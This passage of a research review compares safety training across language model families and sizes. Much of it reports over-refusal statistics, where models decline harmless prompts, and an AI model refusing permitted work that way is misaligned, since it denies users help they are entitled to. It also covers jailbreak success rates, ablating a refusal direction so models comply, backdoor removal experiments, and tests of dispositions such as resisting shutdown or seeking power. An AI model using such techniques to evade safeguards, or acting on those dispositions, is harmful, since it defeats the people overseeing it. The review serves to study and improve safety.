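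One of the two researchers also read 50 XSTest responses on which the judges disagreed, and agreed with the Llama judge on 47 and the Qwen judge on 41. These counts add up to 88, but they can't exceed 50 if the judges gave different labels each time, so the check is hard to interpret. Both judges were also among the audited models and graded their own answers.

The judge in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, GPT-5.5, matched human labels on 95 of 100 responses. That is accurate enough for that study, where models complied with 21% of harmful prompts, but not for distinguishing two models that comply with less than 1%. The safest arrangement is two judges from families outside the comparison, with people labelling a sample of responses from every model, since a judge may make more mistakes on some families than on others.

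### The audit of 21 models

Al Hasan and Biswas published their audit of 21 instruction-tuned models in May 2026. These are some of the results under the Llama judge:

| Model | Over-refusal, OR-Bench | Harmful compliance, OR-Bench | Over-refusal, ToxiGen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2-7B | 10.38% | 0.00% | 6.62% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 17.08% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.67% | 0.46% | 8.61% |
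| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.26% | 4.36% | 1.99% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 0.85% | 4.30% | 3.24% |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.91% | 0.33% | 2.67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 3.32% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.17% | 0.00% | 2.58% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.32% | 0.00% | 3.43% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 0.93% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.13% | 15.69% | 0.64% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | 50.04% |

Qwen2.5-7B did well at both refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones, so a model can be safe on this test without refusing many harmless prompts. Airavata, an Indian model, did badly at both.

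Over-refusal and harmful compliance were uncorrelated across all the models ($r=-0.032$, $p=0.89$), and Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the first gives almost no information about the second. That conclusion depends heavily on Airavata. Without that model, the published OR-Bench figures have a correlation of about −0.38, as we would expect if cautious models made fewer harmful mistakes, though with so few models this could still be chance ($p\approx0.09$). The advice to measure both errors doesn't depend on the correlation, since Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-R1-7B both over-refuse less than 1% of the time but differ enormously in harmful compliance.

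The smallest differences in the table mean very little. OR-Bench has 655 harmful prompts, so Llama-3-8B's rate of 0.30% is about two unsafe answers and Qwen2.5-7B's 0.16% is about one. Distinguishing two such rates reliably would take roughly 18,000 harmful prompts. A rate of zero is also uncertain. The audit reports a rate of 0.00% for Qwen2.5-72B with a margin of error of 0.00, but a model with a true rate of 0.46% would have about a 5% chance of giving no unsafe answers to 655 prompts.

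Over-refusal rates can differ greatly between benchmarks. Airavata's is 40.70% on OR-Bench and 1.56% on XSTest. The XSTest rates also seem to have the wrong denominator. They are all multiples of 1/450, and XSTest has 450 prompts in total, but only 250 of them are safe. Dividing by 250 raises Llama-3-8B's over-refusal rate from 4.22% to 7.6% and Llama-2-7B's from 9.78% to 17.6%. This correction doesn't change the ranking of models, but it is needed before comparing these rates with another study's.

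### Are families stable?

Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that refusal is stable within families across generations and sizes. The Qwen results support this fairly well for over-refusal, which stays below 3% on OR-Bench from Qwen1.5 to Qwen2.5 and from 7B to 72B. But harmful compliance fell from 4.30% to 0.16% over three generations of 7B models.

Refusal behavior varies within the Llama family. Over-refusal on OR-Bench fell from 11.12% in Llama-3-8B to 3.67% in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.26% in Llama-3.3-70B, while harmful compliance rose from 0.30% to 4.36%. The 70B model behaves more like Qwen1.5-7B than like the older Llamas. It is newer and larger than the other two, so the change could come from a new training recipe or from size. On ToxiGen, the audit describes over-refusal as rising from 6.62% in Llama-2-7B to 8.61% in Llama-3.1-8B, but this omits the intermediate version, Llama-3-8B, at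 17.08%.

An analysis of variance, which tests whether groups differ by more than the scatter within them would predict, found no significant difference between Llama and Qwen in over-refusal ($p=0.07$) or harmful compliance ($p=0.14$). This doesn't settle whether the two families differ. The published over-refusal result can be reproduced from three Llama and three Qwen models on ToxiGen, all with 7B or 8B parameters, so it doesn't test the effect of size. In that sample, the variance of over-refusal is 0.12 for Qwen and about 31 for Llama. One could reasonably guess a Qwen model's over-refusal rate from an earlier Qwen model, but Llama's rates vary enough that each model is worth testing.

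Two models in the table give better evidence that the training recipe matters. DeepSeek made its 32B R1 model by training Qwen's 32B base model to imitate the reasoning of the much larger R1. The result has the same size and pretraining as the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, and both rarely over-refuse, at about the same rate. But the DeepSeek model answered 15.69% of OR-Bench's harmful prompts unsafely, compared with none for the Qwen model. Post-training is the obvious explanation for a gap that large.

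### Excess refusal on sensitive questions

The survey study by Zahraei and colleagues examines a different kind of refusal, in which models decline to answer survey questions on sensitive subjects such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance. It subtracts the refusal rate on benign questions from the rate on sensitive ones and calls the result the "safety tax", though "excess refusal" is a better name. The subtraction removes a model's general tendency to refuse survey questions, so a model that refuses everything has an excess refusal of zero. Excess refusal does not measure lost capability or compliance with harmful requests. On average, the instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of sensitive questions and 12.4% of benign ones, an excess of 11.5 points.

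The correlation of 0.169 between size and excess refusal comes from only 17 models. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.6, so a moderate relationship is still possible. Size does seem to have an effect within OLMo-3. The fully trained 7B model had an excess refusal of 9.8 points and the 32B model 25.3, and Zahraei and colleagues treat the training recipe as fixed between them. In Gemma 3, refusal is much lower and doesn't rise steadily with size. The 12B model refused 0.7% of sensitive questions and the 27B model 5.2%, with the 4B model in between. Size may therefore matter in some families and not in others. The test also has only 29 sensitive questions, repeated for 16 countries, so a few of them can change a model's result.

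The effect of training stage is clearer, although OLMo-3-32B's base model complicates it slightly. The base model refused 20.5% of the sensitive questions, supervised fine-tuning lowered the rate to 9.3%, and the later stages raised it to 35.7%. Some of the base model's refusals may be failures to give a usable answer, which are common in base models.

The judge's errors also affected some families more than others. Three people reviewed 500 responses that the judge, a 4B Gemma model, had labelled as refusals, and found that 27.2% contained an answer. These responses typically contained a disclaimer about lacking survey data, followed by a number. Correcting the labels reduced the excess refusal of FANAR-1.9B, an Arabic model, from 20.5 points to 1.9, and that of Aya-Expanse-8B from 27.3 to 11.6. Most other models hardly changed, and OLMo-3-32B's excess refusal rose slightly. Without the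 human check, FANAR's long-winded answers would have made the family seem strongly inclined to refuse.

### What released models can't show

Studies of released models are the right source for someone choosing a model. They are much weaker evidence of why refusal differs between families, because families differ in many ways at once. Even the phrasing of the refusals in the safety data can make a large difference.

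In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested refusal phrasing on four base models, each from a different family. They fine-tuned each model on the same 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, with identical settings. In one version, the answers to harmful requests began with a standard refusal ("Sorry, but I can't help") and then explained why. In another, the answers contained only the explanation.

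Removing the standard refusal sentence reduced over-refusal on XSTest from 61% to 29% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 51% to 25% in Mistral-7B. Harmful compliance on one test rose from 2% to 6% in Llama and from 0% to 6% in Mistral. Kim and Kim think the standard sentence teaches a model to react to alarming words, so that a question about blowing up a balloon gets the same response as one about blowing up a house.

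With the same phrasing, the two families differed by 10 points in the first version and 4 in the second. Changing the phrasing moved each family by 26 to 32 points. If Meta and Mistral had used different phrasing in their own safety data, that alone could have made the released models differ by 30 points, which would have looked like a difference between families.

### The same training on three base models

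Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B with three methods. The first was supervised fine-tuning on 16,000 harmless and 4,000 safety-related prompts. The second used the same prompts but added written reasoning about whether each request was safe. The third was ORPO, a form of preference optimisation that needs no reference model. It adds a comparison of two responses to the ordinary loss on the preferred one:

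$$-\log p_w-\lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_w/(1-p_w)}{p_l/(1-p_l)}\right).$$

Here $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the geometric means of the per-token probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the comparison.

The table shows the results on 2,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, which disguise their intent, and on XSTest's 250 harmless prompts.

| Base model | Training | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
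|---|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 55.5% | 6.0% |
| | Supervised | 47.8% | 59.6% |
| | Supervised with reasoning | 45.3% | 42.8% |
| | ORPO | 21.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 59.1% | 0.4% |
| | Supervised | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| | Supervised with reasoning | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| | ORPO | 3.4% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 51.2% | 17.2% |
| | Supervised | 35.3% | 62.4% |
| | Supervised with reasoning | 36.6% | 24.0% |
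| | ORPO | 18.8% | 32.0% |

In all three families, ORPO always gave the lowest harmful compliance and plain supervised fine-tuning always gave the most over-refusal. A developer could reasonably expect both patterns in a fourth family of similar size.

The three base models started within 8 points of each other on harmful compliance, but ORPO brought Gemma down to 3.4% and left Llama at 21.8%. Adding reasoning almost eliminated over-refusal in Gemma but left it at 42.8% in Llama. Since the models received the same training, these gaps must come from the pretrained models, from how well the shared training settings suited them, or from chance.

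Rough averages from the table suggest that method mattered more than family, though family also had a sizeable effect. The averages for the three methods span 28 points on harmful compliance and 30 on over-refusal, while those for the three families span 10 and 23. The balance may shift with the amount of training. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat models on harmless data and found that safety results grouped mainly by model after 25,000 tokens and began to group by training objective after 400,000.

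The experiment's comparisons between methods are less controlled than those between families. ORPO requires a rejected response for every prompt, so Nguyen and colleagues built a separate dataset for it, using 11,179 prompts from the safety data. The low harmful compliance of ORPO-trained models could partly reflect this different data mix.

The study's confidence intervals account for the choice of prompts but not for the randomness of training. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, across seven chat models fine-tuned on harmless data, changing only the random seed shifted harmful compliance by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. The 18-point gap between Gemma and Llama is probably too large to be a seed effect, but three training runs per model would have settled this.

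### Fail-closed training on five models

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, start from models that already refuse. In many such models, refusal depends heavily on one direction in the activations, and blocking that direction makes the model comply. Their method finds the direction and trains the model to refuse even when it is blocked. It then finds the direction the model now relies on, blocks both, and continues for ten rounds. A second loss keeps the answers to harmless prompts close to the original ones.

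The table shows average harmful compliance over six kinds of jailbreak, and over-refusal on 50 XSTest prompts.

| Model | Harmful compliance before | After | Over-refusal before | After |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2-7B | 14.2% | 1.0% | 28% | 54% |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.9% | 0.5% | 2% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 40.9% | 1.1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.5% | 4.6% | 0% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5% | 1.1% | 6% | 4% |

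Harmful compliance fell by at least 90% in every model. Four of the five ended at about 1%, so their side effects can be compared at roughly equal safety, much as utility loss can be compared at equal forgetting. Over-refusal rose by 26 points in Llama 2, 10 points in the smaller Gemma model, and only 6 points in Llama 3, while it fell by 2 points in Qwen.

Those side effects also depend on how each model was trained and tested. Llama 2 already over-refused so often that Coalson and Hong used a different loss for its harmless prompts. They trained Qwen with LoRA but fully fine-tuned the other models. Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B refused fewer harmless prompts after LoRA than after full fine-tuning, so LoRA may explain part of Qwen's good result. The test had 50 prompts, so each counts for two percentage points, and Qwen's apparent improvement comes from a single prompt. The training data also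 included 200 other XSTest prompts, which probably makes over-refusal look lower than it would on a new test.

Coalson and Hong compared their method, fail-closed training, with four others on five models, and the ranking changed between models. Latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations while training it to refuse, had the lowest harmful compliance on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B. Fail-closed training had the lowest on the other three.

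The sharpest contrast came from a method that trains models to recover with a refusal after a harmful opening. It cut harmful compliance from 40.9% to 2.6% in the 2B Gemma, but only from 47.5% to 39.6% in the 9B version. Over-refusal and several other scores of the 9B model did not change at all, which suggests that the training barely affected its refusals. The larger model may be harder to change, but it is at least as likely that the training settings were too weak for it.

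For a fairer comparison, I would treat refusal training like unlearning and tune each model separately until all of them have the same harmful compliance rate, then compare over-refusal.

### Size within a family

*HarmBench* (2024) reported the best-known early result on size. It tested six families with models from 7B to 70B and found no correlation within families between size and resistance to jailbreaks. Resistance differed greatly between families, which suggested that it depended mainly on training data and procedures. The exception was requests for copyrighted text, which the largest models complied with more often. That test measures whether a model can reproduce the text as well as whether it refuses, and larger models memorise more.

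Those were released models from early 2024, each with its developer's own refusal training. The finding shows that larger models in the same family weren't reliably more resistant, but it doesn't show how size would change the effect of a fixed amount of refusal training.

The controlled experiments provide little evidence about the effect of model size. Nguyen and colleagues used one size per family. Coalson and Hong's two Gemma models are the only pair from the same family and generation. After fail-closed training, the 9B model did worse than the 2B on both types of error, but one of the six jailbreaks accounts for the whole difference in harmful compliance. On the other five, harmful compliance averaged 1.2% for the 9B model and 1.4% for the 2B. The sixth jailbreak scrambles the request, and even before fail-closed training it worked 82% of the time on the 9B model and 21% on the 2B.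 A small model may fail to understand a scrambled request and give a confused answer that counts as safe.

A model may fail to comply with a disguised harmful request because it can't understand the request, rather than because it refuses. This affects any comparison of refusal between sizes, so it is worth first checking that each model can answer harmless requests in the same disguise. If a 2B model can't, its low harmful compliance is weak evidence about its refusal training.

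## How the cost of safety training changes with model size

Safety training can reduce a model's general ability, and it requires training data and compute. Small models seem to lose more ability than large ones, but few studies compare them at the same level of safety. Larger models often need fewer examples to reach a safety target, though each example takes more compute. Researchers have measured how much data and compute are needed for spam filters and multiple-choice questions, but not yet for refusal of harmful requests.

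### Two kinds of cost

The loss of ability is the alignment tax. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}}=\Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}})-\Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}}),$$

where $\Phi$ is the score on tests of general ability, and $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ are the model's parameters before and after safety training. A negative tax means that the model improved.

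The capability loss from safety training, like utility loss in unlearning, depends on how far the training goes, so Canale recommends measuring it once every model has reached the same safety target.

The effort to target is the number of training examples or the amount of compute a developer needs to bring a failure rate below a stated level. It can rise while the tax, the loss on general tests, falls. A 70B model might lose nothing on those tests and still need more compute to reach the target than a 7B model that loses several points.

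### Early results on the tax

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) reported Anthropic's first measurements in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They gave models of up to 52B parameters a prompt with 14 example conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate, and also fine-tuned models to behave as if the prompt were there. This wasn't safety training in today's sense, since none of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request.

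On Lambada, which asks for the last word of a passage, both versions lowered scores slightly, by a similar amount across model sizes. Changing the format of the test questions made a much larger difference than the prompt did. On two Python tests, the prompt made the small models worse and the 13B and 52B models better.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues used RLHF to train models to be both helpful and harmless. They averaged the models' scores on seven tests, including MMLU and HellaSwag. Without worked examples in the prompt, RLHF lowered the scores of small models and raised those of the 13B and 52B models. Canale places the dividing line at about 10B. With examples in the prompt, RLHF barely changed the scores of the two large models.

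That difference suggests that RLHF mostly taught the large models to do what a question asks, which examples in the prompt can also show them, and probably gave them little new knowledge. The gains may also come from the helpfulness data, so they don't show that refusal training alone leaves large models' performance intact. Still, Bai and colleagues were right to warn that conclusions from small models could be wrong for large ones, since RLHF lowered performance in the small models of one series and raised it in the large ones.

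A later paper, *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026), uses "tax" differently, to mean a negative correlation between benchmark scores. Dividing the scores by the width of the model's layers changed this correlation from −0.99 to 0.96 in Pythia, and also made it positive in four other families. The paper concludes that the tax depends on width, data and architecture. However, the 12B Pythia model is ten times as wide as the 70M one. Even two unrelated scores that stay between 40% and 60% would both fall steeply with model size when divided by width, which would make them strongly correlated. The reversal is therefore weak evidence about the cost of safety training.

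### The tax in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1

More recently, Sun and colleagues gave three instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models of different sizes further safety training, using supervised fine-tuning or DPO. The safety score in the table comes from StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, and is higher for safer models. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a word limit.

| Training | Size | Safety before | Safety after | MMLU points lost | IFEval points lost | IFEval share lost |
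|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Supervised | 0.5B | 38.4 | 86.5 | 0.6 | 5.4 | 24% |
| | 3B | 43.1 | 69.2 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 6% |
| | 7B | 44.8 | 90.5 | 1.5 | 7.0 | 11% |
| DPO | 0.5B | 38.4 | 74.8 | 0.4 | 6.5 | 29% |
| | 3B | 43.1 | 59.8 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 4% |
| | 7B | 44.8 | 63.6 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2% |

After supervised training, the 0.5B and 7B models reached similar levels of safety. The 7B model lost more points on IFEval but a smaller share of its original score, so whether the loss grows or shrinks with model size depends on which measure you use. After DPO, the 3B and 7B models also reached similar levels of safety, and the 7B model lost less on both measures. But IFEval has only 541 prompts, so a one-point difference between two models could easily be chance.

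Training on the same DPO data lowered Llama-3.1-8B's IFEval score by 26 points and Qwen2.5-7B's by 1 point. This gap may not be due only to model family, because the training also had a much stronger effect on Llama's safety. Llama's safety score rose to 97.7, while Qwen's reached only 63.6.

LoRA did not reliably reduce the capability loss from safety training. When Sun and colleagues trained Llama with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, the full fine-tuning and LoRA versions both reached a safety score of 99.9, but full fine-tuning lowered the IFEval score by 24 points and LoRA lowered it by 50.

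### Reducing the tax with orthogonal projection

Sun and colleagues' own method, OGPSA, tries to remove the part of each safety update that interferes with general ability. It first calculates reference gradients on small sets of ordinary data, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness. If $g_i$ is one of these gradients, a small change $\Delta\theta$ to the parameters changes the corresponding loss by about

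$$\langle g_i,\Delta\theta\rangle.$$

This is zero if the change is at right angles to $g_i$. The method therefore collects the reference directions in a matrix $U$, whose columns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and replaces the safety gradient $g$ with

$$\tilde g=g-UU^\top g.$$

Suppose a model has only two parameters, with a safety gradient of (3, 4) and a reference gradient of (1, 0). The projected gradient is (0, 4), so training changes only the second parameter. The projection protects the reference loss only for small steps. The reference directions also shift as the model changes, so Sun and colleagues recalculated them every 5 steps for DPO and every 30 for supervised training.

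With supervised training, the projection reduced the IFEval loss to at most 1.3 points at all three Qwen2.5 sizes, and the 0.5B model improved slightly. Safety scores were 1 to 3 points lower than without the projection. With DPO on Llama, the IFEval loss fell from 26 points to 3.5, but the safety score also fell from 97.7 to 85.9, so part of the smaller IFEval loss may come from less safety training. On Qwen2.5-7B, DPO with the projection gave a higher safety score than plain DPO (72.6 against 63.6) and about the same IFEval score.

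These individual results are more informative than the "average gain", Sun and colleagues' summary measure. It averages the percentage changes on ten tests, so a test with a very low starting score can dominate it. For supervised training on Qwen2.5-7B, the projection raised the average gain from 33.9% to 39.1%. That 5-point lead comes entirely from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions on which the model scored 0.8% without the projection and 3.6% with it. If SimpleQA were excluded, plain supervised training would have the higher average.

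OGPSA also adds training time. In one comparison, it took 2 hours 56 minutes, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for plain supervised training and just over 4 hours for mixing in general data. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that earlier remedies also reduced the tax without removing it.

Safety training can also start during pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well, equal to about 1% of the training text of a 6.9B model. In test scenarios, the base model then chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 45% without those documents. Its average score on seven capability tests fell by at most 4 points. The scenarios test choices such as whether to avoid being shut down, rather than refusal. Because these results cover only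 one model size, they don't show whether a larger model would lose less capability.

### The tax in reasoning models

Reasoning models can lose much more than a few points. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained three 32B models for five epochs, with supervision, on 1,000 harmful requests. In one dataset, DirectRefusal, the reasoning was always the same short sentence saying that the model should not answer, followed by a refusal. The other, SafeChain, had long reasoning about each request. GPQA is a set of graduate-level, four-choice science questions.

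| Model | Safety data | GPQA before | GPQA after | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 58.6% | 35.4% | 60.4% | 0.8% |
| | SafeChain | 58.6% | 51.5% | 60.4% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | DirectRefusal | 55.6% | 40.4% | 50.7% | 6.3% |
| | SafeChain | 55.6% | 54.5% | 50.7% | 42.1% |
| LIMO-32B | DirectRefusal | 49.5% | 34.8% | 29.5% | 1.2% |
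| | SafeChain | 49.5% | 41.4% | 29.5% | 30.5% |

DirectRefusal made all three models much safer, but they lost between 50% and 69% of their above-chance GPQA score. On 500 maths problems, s1.1-32B fell from 91.6% to 48.8%, which is below the 65.2% its original Qwen model scored before learning to reason at length.

SafeChain appears to reduce capability less mainly because it improved safety less. After SafeChain training, DeepSeek-R1-32B lost only one point on GPQA but still gave harmful answers to 42% of harmful requests. LIMO-32B lost eight points and became no safer. Huang and colleagues suggest that SafeChain may have reduced the DeepSeek model's capability less because another DeepSeek model generated the data.

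All three models are the same size and share a Qwen ancestor, so the results show how much the data and recipe matter but not how the loss changes with model size. A 32B reasoning model may not have to lose this much performance to become safer. The training data contained no harmless problems with long solutions, and DirectRefusal repeatedly trained the models to stop thinking after one sentence. Adding worked maths problems might prevent much of the loss, as it did when researchers used R²MU to unlearn hazardous knowledge from reasoning models.

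### Why an exponent of 1 is the threshold

Canale models effort to target as a power of model size:

$$B_r(N)=a_rN^{\alpha_r}.$$

Here $B_r(N)$ is the effort needed to correct problem $r$ in a model of size $N$, $a_r$ sets the overall level, and $\alpha_r$ is the scaling exponent. If the developer's budget grows in proportion to size, the share of the budget that goes to the correction is proportional to

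$$\frac{B_r(N)}{N}=a_rN^{\alpha_r-1}.$$

This share falls as models get larger if the exponent is below 1, and rises if it is above 1. For a model 100 times larger, the share falls to a tenth at an exponent of 0.5, stays the same at 1 and rises tenfold at 1.5.

The threshold is $\beta$ for a budget proportional to $N^\beta$, where $N$ is the parameter count. For example, if a developer trains larger models on proportionally more text, pretraining compute grows as $N^2$, so the threshold relative to that compute is 2.

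Counting examples instead of compute also changes the exponent. Training on one example takes compute roughly proportional to model size, so the exponent for compute is the exponent for examples plus 1. If models of every size need 500 examples, the exponent is 0 for examples and 1 for compute.

When several problems need correcting, the one with the largest exponent eventually takes the largest share of the budget. In an invented example, correcting false answers takes 10% of the budget at 1B and has an exponent of 0.5, while correcting flattery takes 0.1% and has an exponent of 1.2. At 1,000B, correcting false answers takes 0.3% and correcting flattery takes 0.4%. An average over many kinds of safety training could therefore look reassuring even as one of them takes a growing share of the budget.

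### Adversarial training of spam filters

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested the most model sizes. They turned Pythia models into classifiers for tasks such as spam detection, and attacked them by searching for ten tokens that would make them mislabel the text. In each round of adversarial training, they generated 200 new attacked examples and trained the classifier on a mixture of attacked and ordinary text.

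Larger classifiers needed fewer rounds of adversarial training than smaller ones to reach the same resistance to attack, but they needed more compute. Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On the spam task, a 6.7B model was easier to attack than a 124M one.

Canale reanalysed their data for eight models, the largest with 2.6B parameters. The target was an attack success rate of at most 10%, with accuracy on ordinary text within two points of its starting value. The compute needed to reach this target grew as model size to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78), while the number of training examples needed fell as model size to the power −0.42. As a share of pretraining compute, the compute needed fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. On three other classification tasks, the exponents for compute were between 0.35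 and 0.49.

The main weakness is that the training schedule differed between sizes. The smallest model had 60 rounds and the largest had 5, and the attacks became stronger over the schedule. Small models therefore spent many rounds on weak attacks, which probably made them look less efficient and lowered the exponent. The four smallest models shared one schedule, but the interval for their exponent of 0.25 runs from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to settle the question.

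The exponent also depends on the method. When Howe and colleagues trained classifiers on random tokens instead of optimised attacks, no classifier of any size reached the target, so the results give a lower limit on the effort but can't be used to estimate an exponent.

For a fixed model size, an attacker could cancel out a doubling of adversarial-training compute by less than doubling attack compute. Attacks required relatively more compute on larger models, so defenders might eventually gain the advantage, but only if the trend continues beyond the sizes tested.

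### The Qwen2.5 pilot

For a second study, Canale trained Qwen2.5 base models from 0.5B to 72B with the same settings at every size. Each run corrected one of three behaviours on two-choice questions:

- **False answers:** choosing a common misconception over the truth. The target was at most 10%.
- **Risky dispositions:** choosing answers that express a wish for power, wealth or survival, or resistance to correction. One question asks whether the model would like to run a small country. The target was at most 5%.
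- **Sycophancy:** agreeing with a view that the user has just stated. The target was at most 55% agreement, where 50% would be expected if the user's view made no difference.

Canale tested each model before training, after 32 and 64 examples, and then at larger numbers of examples. A run succeeded when the model met the target in two tests in a row and its MMLU score stayed within two points of its starting value. In the sycophancy runs, the model also had to avoid favouring one answer letter.

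A fourth experiment used instruction-tuned models from 0.5B to 14B. Canale planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, and tried to remove it with safety training. Half of the training prompts contained the trigger in one version, and none did in the other because the defender didn't know the trigger.

| Correction | Exponent in compute | Interval | Result |
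|---|---:|---:|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Effort grows more slowly than size |
| Risky dispositions | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Effort grows more slowly than size |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, known trigger | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, unknown trigger | None | None | Most runs never reached the target |

The intervals are wider than ordinary 95% intervals because they allow for five analyses at once. Canale put a correction in a category only if its whole interval was below 0.9, between 0.9 and 1.1, or above 1.1.

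An exponent of 0.48 means that correcting the risky dispositions of a model ten times larger takes $10^{0.48}\approx3$ times the compute but only $10^{-0.52}\approx0.3$ times as many examples. If the smaller model needs 1,000 examples, the larger one needs about 300, each of which takes ten times the compute. The compute budget also grows tenfold, so the correction takes up a smaller share of it.

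A behaviour can become more common in larger models without becoming much harder to correct. Before training, agreement with the user's view rose from 61% in the smallest model to 96% in the largest, but the exponent for sycophancy is probably at most slightly above 1. Including the two 72B runs that Canale added later lowers the estimate to 0.83, with an interval from 0.52 to 1.15.

Training against false answers also lowered the rate of risky dispositions by 16 points on average, and training against risky dispositions lowered the rate of false answers by 14. Because the corrections overlap, adding up their separate costs, as in the budget example, could overstate the total.

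When the training prompts included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every size. When they didn't, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples in all five models except the 3B one. This suggests that finding a hidden problem can matter far more than model size. Removal was somewhat artificial, though, because the backdoor was in a frozen adapter that the safety training could counteract but not change. The experiment also used only one trigger and one seed per model.

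### How far the favourable results hold

The low exponents for false answers and risky dispositions describe the whole range from 0.5B to 72B, and much of the advantage comes from the lower end. Leaving out the smaller models raises both:

| Models included | False answers | Risky dispositions |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.5B to 72B | −0.05 | 0.48 |
| 3B to 72B | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| 7B to 72B | 0.63 | 0.59 |
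| Local slope at 72B, from a curved fit | 1.15 | 0.99 |

The slopes at 72B are very uncertain, with 95% intervals from 0.04 to 2.34 and from 0.63 to 1.33, and Canale had not planned these fits in advance. Both intervals include 1, so they don't rule out effort growing as fast as size from 72B upwards. It would therefore be a mistake to use the exponent of 0.48 to predict the effort needed for a 700B model.

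The 10% target for false answers is also easier for large models to reach because they start closer to it. Before training, the 0.5B model gave false answers 53% of the time and the 72B model 12%. When Canale instead measured the training needed to halve each model's starting rate, the exponent rose from 0.09 to 0.57, with an interval from 0.10 to 1.00. (The starting figure is 0.09 rather than −0.05 because this check used the first test that met the target, without a second one to confirm it.) The same change made little difference for risky dispositions, whose starting rate was between 37% and 48% at every size.

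The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, also had trouble for a different reason. It met the target in only one of its six runs on false answers and risky dispositions, because its MMLU score fell too far. The effort to target therefore in effect includes the alignment tax. That is reasonable if a developer won't accept a less capable model, but it means the exponent partly reflects how easily a 0.5B model is damaged.

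Canale repeated both corrections on five Qwen3 base models from 0.6B to 14B and again found exponents below 1, −0.53 for false answers and 0.30 for risky dispositions. The result for false answers held up without the smallest model and with the relative target, but the result for risky dispositions did not. Without the 0.6B model, which never met the target, the exponent for risky dispositions was 0.85, with a 95% interval from 0.52 to 1.20. Among the larger models, the number of examples needed to correct risky dispositions was nearly constant.

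All of these runs used two-choice questions, so the models may partly have learned how to answer the test. The measured effort also excludes the work of finding the problems and the evaluation, which took 45 to 71% of the GPU time for models of 3B parameters and up.

### The missing measurement for refusal

The pilot did not measure refusal of harmful requests. Canale tried jailbreaks during development but dropped them before registering the study. Developers therefore can't use a low exponent for false answers or risky dispositions to estimate how much refusal training a larger model needs.

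Released models give only indirect evidence, since a larger model may refuse more reliably either because it learns faster or because its developer trained it more. *aiXamine* (2026) compared sizes within the Qwen3, Qwen3.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families and found that safety levelled off at around 4B and that the post-training method mattered more than size. Howe and colleagues attacked instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 14B and found that the larger ones were more likely to keep refusing. A plateau at around 4B could partly explain why *HarmBench* found no effect of size in models of 7B and above.

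A direct test could start with the Qwen2.5 base models and train each one on 64, 128, 256 and more examples, keeping the ratio of harmful to harmless requests fixed. The target should limit both errors, for instance to 5% harmful compliance and 10% over-refusal, because a model that refuses everything would meet the first limit. A model's effort to target is the number of examples at which it first meets both limits and still meets them at the next test. Its alignment tax is how much its scores on MMLU, IFEval and written maths problems have dropped at that point, so that models are compared at the same level of safety.

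Models that never meet the limits should stay in the analysis, with the effort they need recorded as more than the largest amount tried. Also reporting a relative target would show whether large models learn to refuse faster or just start closer to the goal. Canale's main runs took 68 GPU hours. A refusal version would take longer because the models would have to write full answers and a judge would have to grade them, but many research groups should still be able to afford it.

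## Testing whether forgetting and refusal hold up at each size

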